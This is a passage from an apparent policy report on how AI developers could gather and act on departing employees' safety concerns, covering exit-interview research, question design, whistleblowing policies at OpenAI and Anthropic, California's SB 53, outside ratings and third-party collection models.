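Trust in the manager made people significantly more willing to talk on eight of the 12 topics. The largest gap was on job stress, where average willingness was 3.93 with a trusted manager and 2.94 with a distrusted one. On senior management it was 3.74 against 3.09, and on pay it hardly differed. Feelings about the company significantly affected willingness on only one topic, the job itself. Giacalone concluded that using an unknown interviewer would probably not help much, and suggested letting leavers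 choose whom to talk to. The suggestion is sensible, but his conclusion about unknown interviewers is untested because he compared only trusted and distrusted managers.

In the other 1988 study, Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon asked 99 employees what they thought about the same 12 topics and how much they would say about each in an exit interview. On seven topics, people with more negative feelings intended to say less. Those who thought worse of their immediate supervisor averaged 3.48 for openness about that supervisor, against 4.26 for the rest. An employer in that position would hear more praise than criticism even if nobody lied. Managers seemed especially guarded about the people above them. Those with a low opinion of senior management averaged 3.25 for openness about it, against 4.50 for those with a high opinion, while other staff showed no such gap. Only 44 of the 99 employees were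 managers, so the groups were small, but the result matters for AI developers because team leaders often know why someone cut a test short.

People's candour also depends on the subject. *Exit Interviews* (Skeaton and Ford, 2018) found that people saw interpersonal problems as more sensitive and threatening than job conditions, and were less likely to disclose them. *Willingness to Report Unethical Behavior in Exit Surveys* (Giacalone, Knouse and Pollard, 1999) found that MBA students' willingness to discuss misconduct varied across different kinds, from illegal corporate activity to petty dishonesty. A missed safety test can involve both working conditions and interpersonal problems. Petra would probably find it easier to write that her team lacked time than that her manager told colleagues to go ahead without the results.

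The two 1988 studies and the MBA study measured what people thought they would say, not what they said, and most of the research concerns ordinary reasons for resigning, such as pay and supervision. The evidence therefore gives a good idea of what makes leavers cautious, but no estimate of how many safety concerns an AI developer would miss. It is also unclear whether leavers are more honest than current staff. Stehlík (2024), in *Are people during exit surveys more honest in their responses*, compared exit surveys with engagement surveys of current staff and regarded his conclusion as uncertain.

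### Why answers change after people leave

The researchers changed more than the timing in these comparisons, so the results don't prove that people tell the truth once they have left. Lefkowitz and Katz compared a conversation with a later questionnaire, so people answering the questionnaire had more distance from the job and also did not have to face anyone. In Hinrichs's comparison, the managers' interviews and the posted questionnaire differed in timing, format and who was asking.

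The same problem affects a commercial study described in Quirk's, a market research magazine. An outside firm interviewed 300 of a company's former employees, who gave different reasons for leaving than they had in their exit interviews, including problems the company had not known about. Both the interviewer and the timing had changed, so the study cannot show whether people were more candid because time had passed or because they were talking to an outsider. The research firm also wrote the article, and it had an interest in the answer.

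Separating the effect of who conducts the interview from the effect of when it happens would require an experiment. A company could randomly assign leavers to an internal or an outside interviewer, and to an interview before they leave or six months afterwards, and ask all four groups the same questions. With 80 leavers a year, each group would have only 20 people, which is enough to detect only a large difference. To detect a modest one, several developers would probably have to pool their results.

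A later answer may also differ without being more honest. William Werhane of the consultancy Hay Group Insight, writing in Workforce, points out that people may not have fully examined their feelings when they leave. Those feelings can also keep changing for reasons largely unrelated to the old job. Suppose Petra resigned because of the tests, the long hours and a wish to live closer to her family. After six months at a nonprofit whose staff often criticise her old employer, she may sincerely remember the tests as the main reason.

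This matters less for facts than for motives. Her feelings don't change whether her team finished the tests before the company used the model, and she is most likely to get the date right while she can still look it up. Her account of why she kept quiet may improve once she no longer needs a reference. An AI developer therefore has a stronger case than most employers for asking people about events before they leave, and about pressure and omissions both before they leave and again later.

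### Interviews that build goodwill

König and colleagues think employers have been judging exit interviews by the wrong standard, because a company holds one partly to leave a good impression. Their 2017 survey of 164 Germans who had resigned from a job fits that view. The 67 who had had an exit interview felt more attached to their former employer than the others did (2.93 against 2.37 out of 5) and complained about it somewhat less (2.03 against 2.30). Much of the difference was associated with feeling that the company had treated them fairly as they left.

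The interviews may not have caused this, since some of the goodwill was probably there beforehand. The survey took place at a single point in time, and people who resigned politely were more likely to get an interview. Of those who had given notice in a friendly or correct way, 46% had one, compared with 21% of those who had left abruptly, in anger or without explanation.

Both explanations should concern a company that wants to hear about safety failures. If interviews do create goodwill, they may make people less inclined to complain even when the company has learned nothing. In the German sample, interviews lasted 26 minutes on average, and in four cases out of five the interviewer was the leaver's direct supervisor, often the person a complaint would be about. If instead companies mostly interview people who leave on good terms, they miss those who may have the most to say.

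Dismissed staff are even easier to miss. Only about half of the practitioners in Johns and Singer's survey said their organisation interviewed everyone who left, and most of the others said it interviewed only people who had resigned. Such a rule would exclude the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026. A dismissed employee may well have a grievance, but the company can check her account of a test against its records.

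### Comparing the formats

In a live interview, the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. If Petra says that testing needs more time, a good interviewer will ask when it last ran short, and may hear about the spring. This is particularly useful with people who raise problems indirectly. Kulik, Rae and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Still be Friends?*, interviewed people who had recently resigned, and found that those who left over problems in the job tended to begin with hints and become more direct over several conversations. Their managers often failed to use these openings. A leaver who says she wants "a new challenge" may be hinting at a problem in her current job and waiting to see whether anyone asks about it.

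Leavers are also not anonymous to their interviewer, and some people will not criticise a company to its representative's face. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, makes this point in an article and admits that the profession finds it hard to accept. A written survey removes that awkwardness, lets people check dates and makes answers easier to compare, but nobody can follow up on a vague reply.

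König and colleagues consider a written survey worse than an interview, because the leaver cannot start a conversation and may feel less respected. But they did not compare the two formats, and they measured goodwill rather than candour, so a company that wants information has less reason to prefer interviews.

The available response rates come from very different settings. Lehigh University's *HR By The Numbers* reports 64% for its exit interviews in the 2017–18 financial year and 69% a year earlier. *Faculty Retention & Exit Survey* (Benson, De and colleagues, 2016) reports 51% among academics contacted online, but that figure combines people who had left with people their university had persuaded to stay. The commercial study in Quirk's reached 33%, which the firm called extremely high for its kind of research.

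| | Live interview before leaving | Written survey | Follow-up after 6–12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth** | High, if the interviewer asks about particular events | Lower, though people can take their time and check records | High in a conversation, lower on a form |
| **Anonymity** | None towards the interviewer | Possible, but weak in a small team | Limited, because someone must keep contact details |
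| **Response rate** | 64% and 69% at Lehigh University | 51% in Benson and colleagues' survey, with leavers and stayers combined | 33% in the study in Quirk's |
| **Recall** | Good, especially with access to documents | Good before departure | Weaker for dates, and hindsight may alter the reasons |

If 30 people leave a developer in a year, a 64% response rate would give it about 19 accounts and a 33% rate only about ten. A developer that relied on the later follow-up alone would probably hear from fewer people, and perhaps mainly from those with strong feelings. The most useful arrangement is to send written questions first, hold an interview a few days later to explore the answers, and use the later follow-up as a supplement.

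### The order of steps

Each step below removes a reason for keeping quiet. The order of the steps matters as much as the steps themselves, because a promise about who will read the answers does little for someone who thinks her contract forbids her to give them.

1. **Send any waiver in writing before inviting feedback.** As well as listing what it waives, the letter should say that answering the exit questions will not breach any agreement. If the company asks first and sends the waiver afterwards, Petra will answer under the old terms as she remembers them. She may not know that telling her own employer about its own tests would rarely breach a confidentiality agreement. The company would then read "no concerns" where she meant "nothing I am sure I may tell you".

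2. **Separate feedback from signatures and payment.** The person who asks about safety should not be the one who collects the signed release or sets the severance pay, and the two meetings should fall on different days. A leaver who has seven days to accept three months' salary will otherwise treat every question as part of the negotiation. The company should also confirm in writing that neither her answers nor a refusal to answer will affect her pay, her reference or her right to sell shares. Because a tender offer may come years later, moving the meeting by a week cannot deal with that last worry.

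3. **State who will see the answers.** The notice should give names or job titles, and say whether readers will see the original words or a summary. It should also explain when the company would have to break confidence. SHRM's *Making Exit Interviews Work* deals with the damage when comments leak back to a manager, and with the need to explain the limits of confidentiality first. Suppose Petra tells human resources that her manager approved the early use of the model, and the manager hears of it a week before writing her reference. She will regret having answered, and her former colleagues are likely to find out why.

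4. **Ask while the leaver still has access to her work.** A week or two before the last day is usually late enough for the decision to be final and early enough to check a date. Woods and Macaulay, whom Johns and Singer cite, advised employers in 1987 to finish the interview before the departure date and keep the last day for administration. The company should send the questions in advance, which only 38% of the practitioners said their organisations did. Without that notice, Petra would have to remember in half an hour what happened over four years. She should also receive a dated copy of her answers. In Britain, it could later help her show that she had told her employer first.

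5. **Ask again after six to twelve months.** Advisers disagree about the best interval. Werhane suggests three to six months, while Joseph Gibbons of the FutureWork Institute told Workforce's *Weighing the Truth of Exit Interviews* (2003) that interviews a year later gave "much more honest results", though he offered no figures. Six to twelve months is a compromise that gives people time to settle into a new job before they forget too much. If the company skips this step, it loses the answers of anyone who was waiting for a reference or a visa.

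Before an employee's last day, the company should ask for a private email address and for permission to use it for the later follow-up. Employers nearly always close the email accounts of people who leave, which is partly why König and colleagues found their participants through personal contacts and social networks. The follow-up should repeat the original questions word for word, since new wording could itself change the answers. Adding the question "Did you leave anything out last time, and if so, why?" would help to show whether a person has become more candid or has simply changed her mind, which the older studies could not easily tell apart. The company should avoid sending the questions just before a tender offer.

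The order needs to change for people who leave without notice. A company should not ask for feedback on a day like Tomek Korbak's last at OpenAI, when a guard walked him out, because the answers are unlikely to be useful. It can send the waiver and the questions to the person's home a few weeks later. Because people who have left this way can no longer open their files, the form should let them describe a document and roughly where it is, so that someone at the company can find and preserve it.

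### Questions for people leaving an AI developer

Standard exit forms cover pay, training and managers. An AI developer can keep those questions, but it also needs to ask about events that only its staff could have seen. The ten questions below fit on two pages, and each appears beside a vague question that a company might ask instead.

| Specific question | Vaguer version |
|---|---|
| In your last 12 months here, did anyone shorten, skip or postpone a safety test? Which model was it for, and who decided? | Was testing adequate? |
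| Did the company use a model internally before finishing the checks that its own policy required? | Do you have any views on how we deploy models? |
| Did the company miss or quietly reinterpret a commitment in its published safety framework? Which one? | Does the company take safety seriously? |
| Did you raise a safety concern that nobody answered within a month? Whom did you tell? | Did you feel heard? |
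| Did anyone ask you to soften, delay or remove a finding about a model's risks? | Do we have an open culture? |
| Did the company tell the public, investors or a government anything about safety that you knew to be wrong or incomplete? | Are we transparent? |
| Which safety problem will have nobody working on it after you leave? | What could we do better? |
| Is there a subject you have avoided, at work or in these answers, because of a contract? You need not name it. | Is there anything you would like to add? |
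| Have you held anything back for another reason, such as your shares, a reference or loyalty to colleagues? | Did you feel comfortable speaking up? |
| Which event or decision did most to make you leave? Would you have stayed if it had gone differently? | Why are you leaving? |

Petra could truthfully answer "mostly" when asked whether testing was adequate, and the company would learn nothing. If the question is specific and she has to name an event, a model and a decision, someone can check her answer. The company also needs fewer answers, because if a single leaver reports that a team skipped a test, investigators can compare her account with the test records. SHRM's article warns that results from one or two interviews are only anecdotal, which is right if the company wants to know how many staff dislike their pay.

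The company can use the question about contracts to find out whether its terms are still stopping people from sharing something. Someone can tick "yes" without disclosing a secret, and the company can then send a clearer waiver and ask again. If several people tick "yes" after the company has withdrawn its non-disparagement clause, the confidentiality agreement is the more likely obstacle.

Specific questions have drawbacks too. They can suggest answers, and a resentful leaver may report an ordinary delay as a skipped test, so the company should investigate a "yes" before accepting it. Company lawyers may prefer vague questions, because a written "yes" is evidence that the company knew about the problem. An answer reporting that the company broke a commitment in its published framework may also be a protected disclosure.

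The form should let people choose between "yes", "no", "I don't know" and "I prefer not to answer". It should also ask whether their job allowed them to see what the questions cover. If 20 leavers answer "no" to the question about tests and 17 of them worked in sales, the company has heard from only three people who could have known. Leavers should not describe the details of an unrepaired weakness in a model's safeguards on a survey form. The form should let them report that the weakness exists and direct them to a secure channel for the rest.

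Some of these questions are worth asking current staff too. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared exit interviews with a study that followed both leavers and stayers for a year, as ways of explaining resignations among nurses at the same hospital. Exit interviews don't include the people who stay. If six of 20 leavers from the testing teams report a shortened test, the company may conclude that shortened tests make people leave. If the same share of stayers report one, that explanation looks weaker, although the company has found a bigger safety problem.

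### What is public about AI developers' own exit interviews

No major AI developer appears to have published the questions it asks departing staff, the share who answer, or a summary of what they say. There is also no public account of any developer asking former staff the same questions again months later.

Google evidently holds exit interviews, since Axios's sources said the Pentagon contract often came up in them. Press reports do not establish whether Google asks leavers about safety testing or waits for them to raise it. Mikita Balesni did not report being asked for his views on safety in his "exit call" at OpenAI, but that was a dismissal call, which is a poor guide to how the company treats people who resign.

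## Receiving and acting on exit feedback inside the company

Petra's answers can help only if they reach someone who understands the unfinished tests, has the power to act and did not make the decision she is criticising. Few people at an AI developer meet all three conditions. Developers often have separate channels for staff who report wrongdoing, but an exit answer given to human resources may never reach them. OpenAI's published rules for its channels do not mention exit interviews.

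### Recipients and their conflicts of interest

Petra's manager could probably fix the problem fastest, because he knows the tests and the people. But he may have approved the early use of the model, and he will write her reference. Staff may worry that a manager will hear about a concern even if they take it elsewhere. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, mentions a former insider who said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in whistleblowing training.

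Human resources staff usually have no stake in the test results. But they often handle the release of claims and the severance pay in the same week, and few could tell a dangerous gap in testing from a routine delay. If Petra names her manager, they may treat her answer as a personnel dispute.

Company lawyers can recognise a protected disclosure and make sure nobody deletes the records. But their client is the company, and they may be the ones who would enforce Petra's contract. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that such lawyers must serve the company's interests and need not pass complaints to the government. The company might also claim attorney-client privilege over the lawyers' discussions of her report, which could keep useful evidence out of a later retaliation case.

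A compliance department exists to find breaches of rules, so it has a better reason to investigate. Its independence depends on who appoints its head and sets her pay. It may also investigate leaks, so a leaver who mentions that she discussed the tests with an outside evaluator could herself be investigated.

The company's safety lead will understand a departing employee's safety concern best, but may have approved the decision that prompted it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives any reports that the company has broken its safety policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the same officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions.

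A board committee can overrule all of these people. At OpenAI, for example, the board can reverse management's safety decisions. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. They cannot investigate every exit form themselves, though they can insist on seeing the serious ones.

Since every recipient has some conflict of interest, the safest arrangement is to send each answer about safety to two people at once, such as a compliance officer and a senior safety researcher from another team. If the answer criticises either of them, it should go to the board committee instead.

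AIWI also cites research that people who reported internally account for over 90% of retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That share does not show whether internal or external reporting is riskier, because it doesn't account for how many people use each route, and most people who report wrongdoing try the company first. A stronger reason for caution is that the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who have told their company but not the SEC.

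### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. Its examples include gaps in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety framework. Petra's complaint would clearly qualify as an AI safety concern.

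OpenAI prefers staff to raise such concerns in ordinary working discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. People can report anonymously through the line, and Compliance can ask them questions without learning who they are. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them.

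OpenAI's next steps depend on whether it classifies the report as a misconduct allegation or a safety concern. For misconduct allegations, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. Compliance and experts review whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. Compliance can then refer the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation.

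Petra's concern could count as a safety concern or as misconduct, because OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct. She knows the tests were unfinished, but she may not know whether the person who approved the model meant to break the rule. If Compliance treated her report as a safety concern, it could find that senior people had known the tests were unfinished and accepted the risk, then close the case as a business decision. She would learn that the review had ended, but perhaps not whether anyone had checked that the model was safe.

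OpenAI's ban on retaliation is fairly broad, and includes isolating someone who has spoken up. But its examples, such as dismissal, demotion and harassment, concern current employees. OpenAI does not mention references or tender offers, which matter more to someone who leaves.

OpenAI's policy mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union. The main policy covers employees, agents, interns and others who provide services to OpenAI. Britain has no entry in the appendix. OpenAI says a missing entry means that a country's law either does not apply to the company or adds no terms, but British law does protect former workers. The Integrity Line's web address is public, so Petra could probably still use it after leaving. But outside the EU she could not rely on the policy's protection against retaliation, so she would do better to report during her notice period.

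The table compares the policy with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which it replaced.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 pages | 13 pages |
| Safety matters covered | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern about harm |
| Suggested recipients | Manager, human resources, Legal or the Integrity Line | Colleagues in normal discussions, Compliance or the Integrity Line |
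| Reply about a safety concern | Case by case | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline |
| Attempts to identify anonymous reporters | Expressly forbidden | No express ban, but OpenAI says it cannot see identifying metadata |

The biggest improvement is that Compliance now reviews complaints about decisions that break no rule, such as a product launch. In 2024, OpenAI sent these complaints to the team responsible for the subject, which might have been the team that made the decision. OpenAI's ban on seeking out anonymous reporters is gone, which is a step backwards because a colleague may be able to guess who wrote a report from what it describes.

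AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy. It judged that the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already been working on the revision. AIWI still found no right of appeal and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from Legal and senior executives. It was also unsure whether staff could enforce the promises in court. Its assessment is slightly generous because it welcomes the new deadlines without mentioning that they apply only to misconduct.

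### Anthropic's policy and the companies that publish none

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished rules. Petra could use the whistleblowing policy if the Responsible Scaling Policy required her tests, but not if she had noticed a new danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not yet cover. OpenAI's definition would cover both cases.

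Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. At the time, the officer was Jared Kaplan and the president was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Both are founders, so a complaint about one founder could still go to another.

AIWI read the policy as written for employees and board members, and apparently open to research partners. The policy did not specify whether former employees could use it, so a leaver should ask for written confirmation. AIWI welcomed the company's promise, which no other frontier developer had made, to check through internal and external reviews that it follows its own policy.

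Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation. In an earlier survey by the institute, Google described this code as its public policy and said that several internal policies also applied.

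Meta gives its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy only to the people the policy covers. It told the institute that it was writing a further procedure for AI risks, under which every report would ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These two officers should understand the subject, but they may have taken part in the decisions that staff complain about. xAI says its staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but has not published the details of its internal process.

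### The internal process that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risks and requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees can use it to report, in good faith, such a risk or a breach of the state's frontier AI law. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. The Future of Life Institute lists a matching requirement in an Illinois law, SB 315.

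Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a report. That exception is important at founder-led companies, where the person accused may otherwise receive the report.

The law leaves the rest of the channel's design to the company. It does not require an investigator from outside the criticised team or set a deadline for finishing, so a company could spend a year sending monthly updates that say only that the report is still under review. The channel is for covered employees, but the updates go to whoever made the report, so Petra could reasonably argue that she should keep receiving them after she leaves. She would then need a channel that works without a company login.

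AIWI thought OpenAI's January policy met SB 53's core requirements, but found no commitment in it to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this without stating it in the policy. It lets all its personnel use the anonymous line, not only the risk specialists whom the law clearly covers.

### Following one exit answer

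Suppose Petra writes on a Monday that the company used a model internally in the spring before her team had finished testing it. She names the model and the executive who approved its use. The company needs to take the steps below and keep evidence of each, because Petra and the board could not learn what it did from a statement that it "took the matter seriously".

**The company should decide whether the hazard is urgent.** Someone with technical knowledge should check the same day whether the model is still running and whether anyone has since completed the tests. If the model still has access to the company's code and the tests remain unfinished, a person with authority to restrict that access must hear about it immediately. It is not always clear who that is. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment independently of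 its executives. If the team finished the tests in June and found nothing, the company can investigate at a normal pace. A vaguer answer, such as "testing is always rushed", may become useful when other leavers write the same thing, but the company should never wait for a pattern before acting on a hazard one person has described clearly. The evidence that the company completed this step is a dated note of the decision and its reasons and, in an urgent case, a system record of when someone restricted the model.

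The company should log Petra's answer in the same register as reports from current staff, using a system that records any later change. The entry should contain her own words, the date, the people who have seen them and the deadline for a finding. Petra should receive the entry number, and the company has to preserve her messages and test files before it deletes her account. An auditor can check this step by comparing the number of answers with the number of entries. If eight leavers ticked "yes" to a question about skipped tests and the register has only six entries, two answers are missing.

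**The investigator should come from outside the criticised team.** They must not report to the executive whom Petra named, and they need to understand test records. A small developer may need to hire an outside expert. The central facts should be easy to establish, since usage logs will show when staff first used the model and the testing system will show what was complete by then. Finding out who knew will be harder. A signed declaration of interests, an organisation chart from the time of the decision and a list of the records examined would show whether the investigation was independent and thorough.

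A company could acknowledge every report within two working days and produce a finding within 30 days, as OpenAI roughly aims to do for misconduct. Complicated cases will take longer, but it is important that any overdue case goes automatically to the board committee, so that the investigator cannot leave it unresolved. The register should show the original deadline, any extension and the name of the person who agreed to it.

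The company's reply to Petra, the former employee who raised the concern, needs to tell her what the investigator found, what the company changed and how she can challenge the result. It can be specific, because her confidentiality agreement still binds her. The company should ask her, "Have we understood your concern correctly?", because an investigator can thoroughly answer the wrong question. Her response is better evidence that the company understood her than a copy of the reply, which proves only that the company sent it. Someone should also contact her after the next tender offer to ask whether the company treated her like other shareholders. OpenAI may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain misconduct cases, which would be too early to find unequal treatment in a later tender offer.

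Directors should receive the number of exit responses that raise safety concerns, a summary of each serious case, and a list of cases that are overdue or were closed without action. Executives criticised in the responses should not edit this report. Minutes that record the directors' questions and decisions are better evidence that they considered the feedback than a slide in the board papers. If a departing employee warns that models are running internally before their tests are complete, and the directors decide to prohibit this, the company could build the rule into its deployment software. A later record of the software blocking an untested model would show that the warning had led to a change.

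The company also needs to check that the whole process works, and internal auditors are well placed to do this because they report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors examine how concerns reach senior decision-makers, drawing on evidence such as staff interviews and incident records. They expect such audits to be cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models themselves. But Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to internal audit in seven of the 12 safety frameworks they reviewed, including those of OpenAI and Meta.

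### What the outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, which it groups into five categories. It took most of them from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, then added some specific to AI. A company gets 0 for any item on which the institute has no information. The scores for the five best-known developers were:

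| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** | **1.0** |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although its policy sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct. Without those marks, its overall score would fall to about 4.6, just below Meta's. It also received 0 for anonymous two-way communication, which the Integrity Line offers, and full marks for that would raise the score back to about 4.8. Google's score depends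 largely on what the company told the institute about rules that outsiders cannot read.

None of the nine companies in the index got any points for measuring how well its system works, or for watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation. Only Google got any points for an appeals process, and it got half marks.

Stelling and colleagues produced a very different ranking. They scored how far each company's safety framework commits it to a "speak-up culture", and gave Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others got 10% or less. xAI did well because its framework includes whistleblower protections. OpenAI lost marks because its framework doesn't commit to non-retaliation, although its separate Raising Concerns Policy does. The percentages therefore depend on where companies publish their commitments as much as on what they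 commit to.

AIWI rates companies only on openness. A company is at Level 0 if it discloses little more than the existence of a policy, Level 1 if outsiders can read the policy and its procedures, and Level 2 if it also publishes evidence of how the system performs. AIWI's table puts only OpenAI at Level 1, although an AIWI post from December 2025 described Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish its policy. None of the six developers in the table has reached Level 2.

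### Publishing results

A company can have a good policy and still treat critics badly. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's scores reasonable but thought the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined them. The institute therefore assesses reporting culture separately from policy. One of its signs of good practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

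AIWI found no major AI developer that regularly publishes figures on whistleblowing cases, though Anthropic has informally given some information on the use of its reporting system in a review with METR. Companies in other industries publish more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published such figures, most of them in their annual reports.

The number of reports means little by itself. AIWI describes a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. The study found that firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines. Staff at those firms may have trusted the reporting system more, or the firms may have been better managed in other ways.

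A useful statement would cover what happened to the reports. A developer could state, for example, that 26 of 34 leavers answered its safety questions, that five reported a concern and that investigators confirmed three of those concerns. It could add how many cases it finished on time, what it changed as a result and how many of the five leavers thought it had handled their concern properly. The last figure would be the hardest to improve by rewriting the company's policy.

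## Having an outside body collect the feedback

Under third-party administration, an outside body collects Petra's exit feedback, so the manager who will write her reference never sees her form. This may make people more willing to talk, but it cannot make a company act on what they say.

Staff at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut kept quiet about safety faults in the 1990s because they feared retaliation. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, staff did report faults, but managers left them uncorrected for long periods. In 2002, workers found that leaking coolant had eaten away nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's head, leaving a quarter of an inch of metal. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, describes both cases for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

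A confidential outside interviewer might have helped at Millstone, but at Davis-Besse one would probably have collected complaints that managers already had. An AI developer can find out whether its problem is collecting concerns or acting on them by asking departing staff if they raised a concern that nobody answered. If most of those with concerns say yes, the company should improve its investigations before it pays for a new way to collect complaints.

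An outside body also cannot cancel Petra's contract with her employer. A university can promise her confidentiality, but that promise binds only the university, and the company could still sue her for breaching her NDA. The law protects such conversations only in some places, so she needs a waiver from the company before she answers.

### Who could do it

The table gives the usual position for each kind of body. A contract can change much of it, especially who holds the raw answers.

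| Body | Who pays | Who holds the raw answers | Can a court obtain them? | Can it understand a technical concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey firm | The company | The firm or the company | Yes | Rarely |
| Law firm | The company | The firm, for the company | Often not, unless the company agrees | Rarely |
| Ombudsman | The company | The ombudsman, who may keep few notes | Perhaps; American courts have disagreed | Depends on the person |
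| Safety auditor | Usually the company, sometimes donors | Depends on the contract | Yes | Yes, if it specialises in testing AI models |
| University or nonprofit | Grants or donors, sometimes the company | The university or nonprofit | Usually | Varies widely |
| Regulator | The public | The state | Sometimes, depending on the country | Varies widely |

A survey firm can handle many answers cheaply, and its independence depends partly on who hires it. The consultancy Willis Towers Watson has surveyed staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for over 20 years, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020). The firm works for the Inspector General, who audits and investigates the agency, rather than for the managers whom staff are judging. An AI developer could copy this by having a board committee hire the firm. But a survey firm may count five reports of skipped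 tests without recognising which skipped test is dangerous.

Law firms have more experience of difficult interviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists attorney-client privilege as one of their advantages because it can keep sensitive findings out of court, but this benefits the company. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the privilege can cover what staff tell the company's lawyers, but it belongs to the company. The lawyers could tell the executives who hired them Petra's name and what she said, and the company could later give both to a prosecutor without her consent. A law firm working for the company is therefore a poor choice of neutral collector.

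An ombudsman hears concerns informally and independently of management, either as an employee or under an outside contract. In two cases against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, a federal trial court in the United States ruled in 1991 that conversations with the company's ombudsman were privileged, but a federal appeals court refused to protect them in 1997. Because such conversations may not be privileged, many ombudsmen keep few records, which protects Petra but leaves an investigator with little to check.

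*Third-party compliance reviews* rates AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research high for AI expertise and low for experience of compliance reviews. It gives the four largest accounting firms the opposite ratings, and suggests that a firm of each kind could work together. Exit feedback needs a similar combination, with an experienced interviewer to run the process and a technical specialist to read the safety answers. However, few organisations do this technical work, so the specialist may know the person leaving. Petra may also be hoping for a job at the organisation that interviews her.

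Universities and nonprofits can be the most independent collectors of feedback if the labs don't fund them, but they cannot promise complete secrecy. Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that their interviews would stay sealed until they died, but American courts made the college hand over some of the recordings to British investigators. That case concerned a murder, and a court might rule differently in a dispute over whether a lab skipped a test. Researchers who delete participants' names would still have much less to hand over.

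A regulator has legal powers that none of the others have. But it may be interested only in breaches of its own rules, and it can fail in the same ways as the companies it supervises. Lochbaum writes that the NRC knew about unsafe refuelling at Millstone and tolerated it until its own Inspector General intervened. He also reports that in 2015, 13% of NRC staff said they could not disclose a suspected violation without fear of reprisal, up from 8% in 2010. The EU's AI reporting tool is still new, and an article from Coventry University praises it but says its effectiveness is not yet known.

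### Aviation reports that the regulator never sees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine American pilots and suspend their certificates, so it is an awkward recipient for a pilot's account of her own mistake. In 1975 it started a voluntary reporting programme and, within months, arranged for the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how this works. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics or anyone else can send NASA a report, which goes through these steps:

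1. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it to the FAA and the responsible agency with the reporter's name still attached.
2. If the report is unclear, NASA can contact the reporter using the details on a detachable identity strip.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. She now has proof that she reported, and NASA no longer has her name on file.
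4. Staff delete anything else that could identify her or the other people involved. NASA (2021) includes company names in this.
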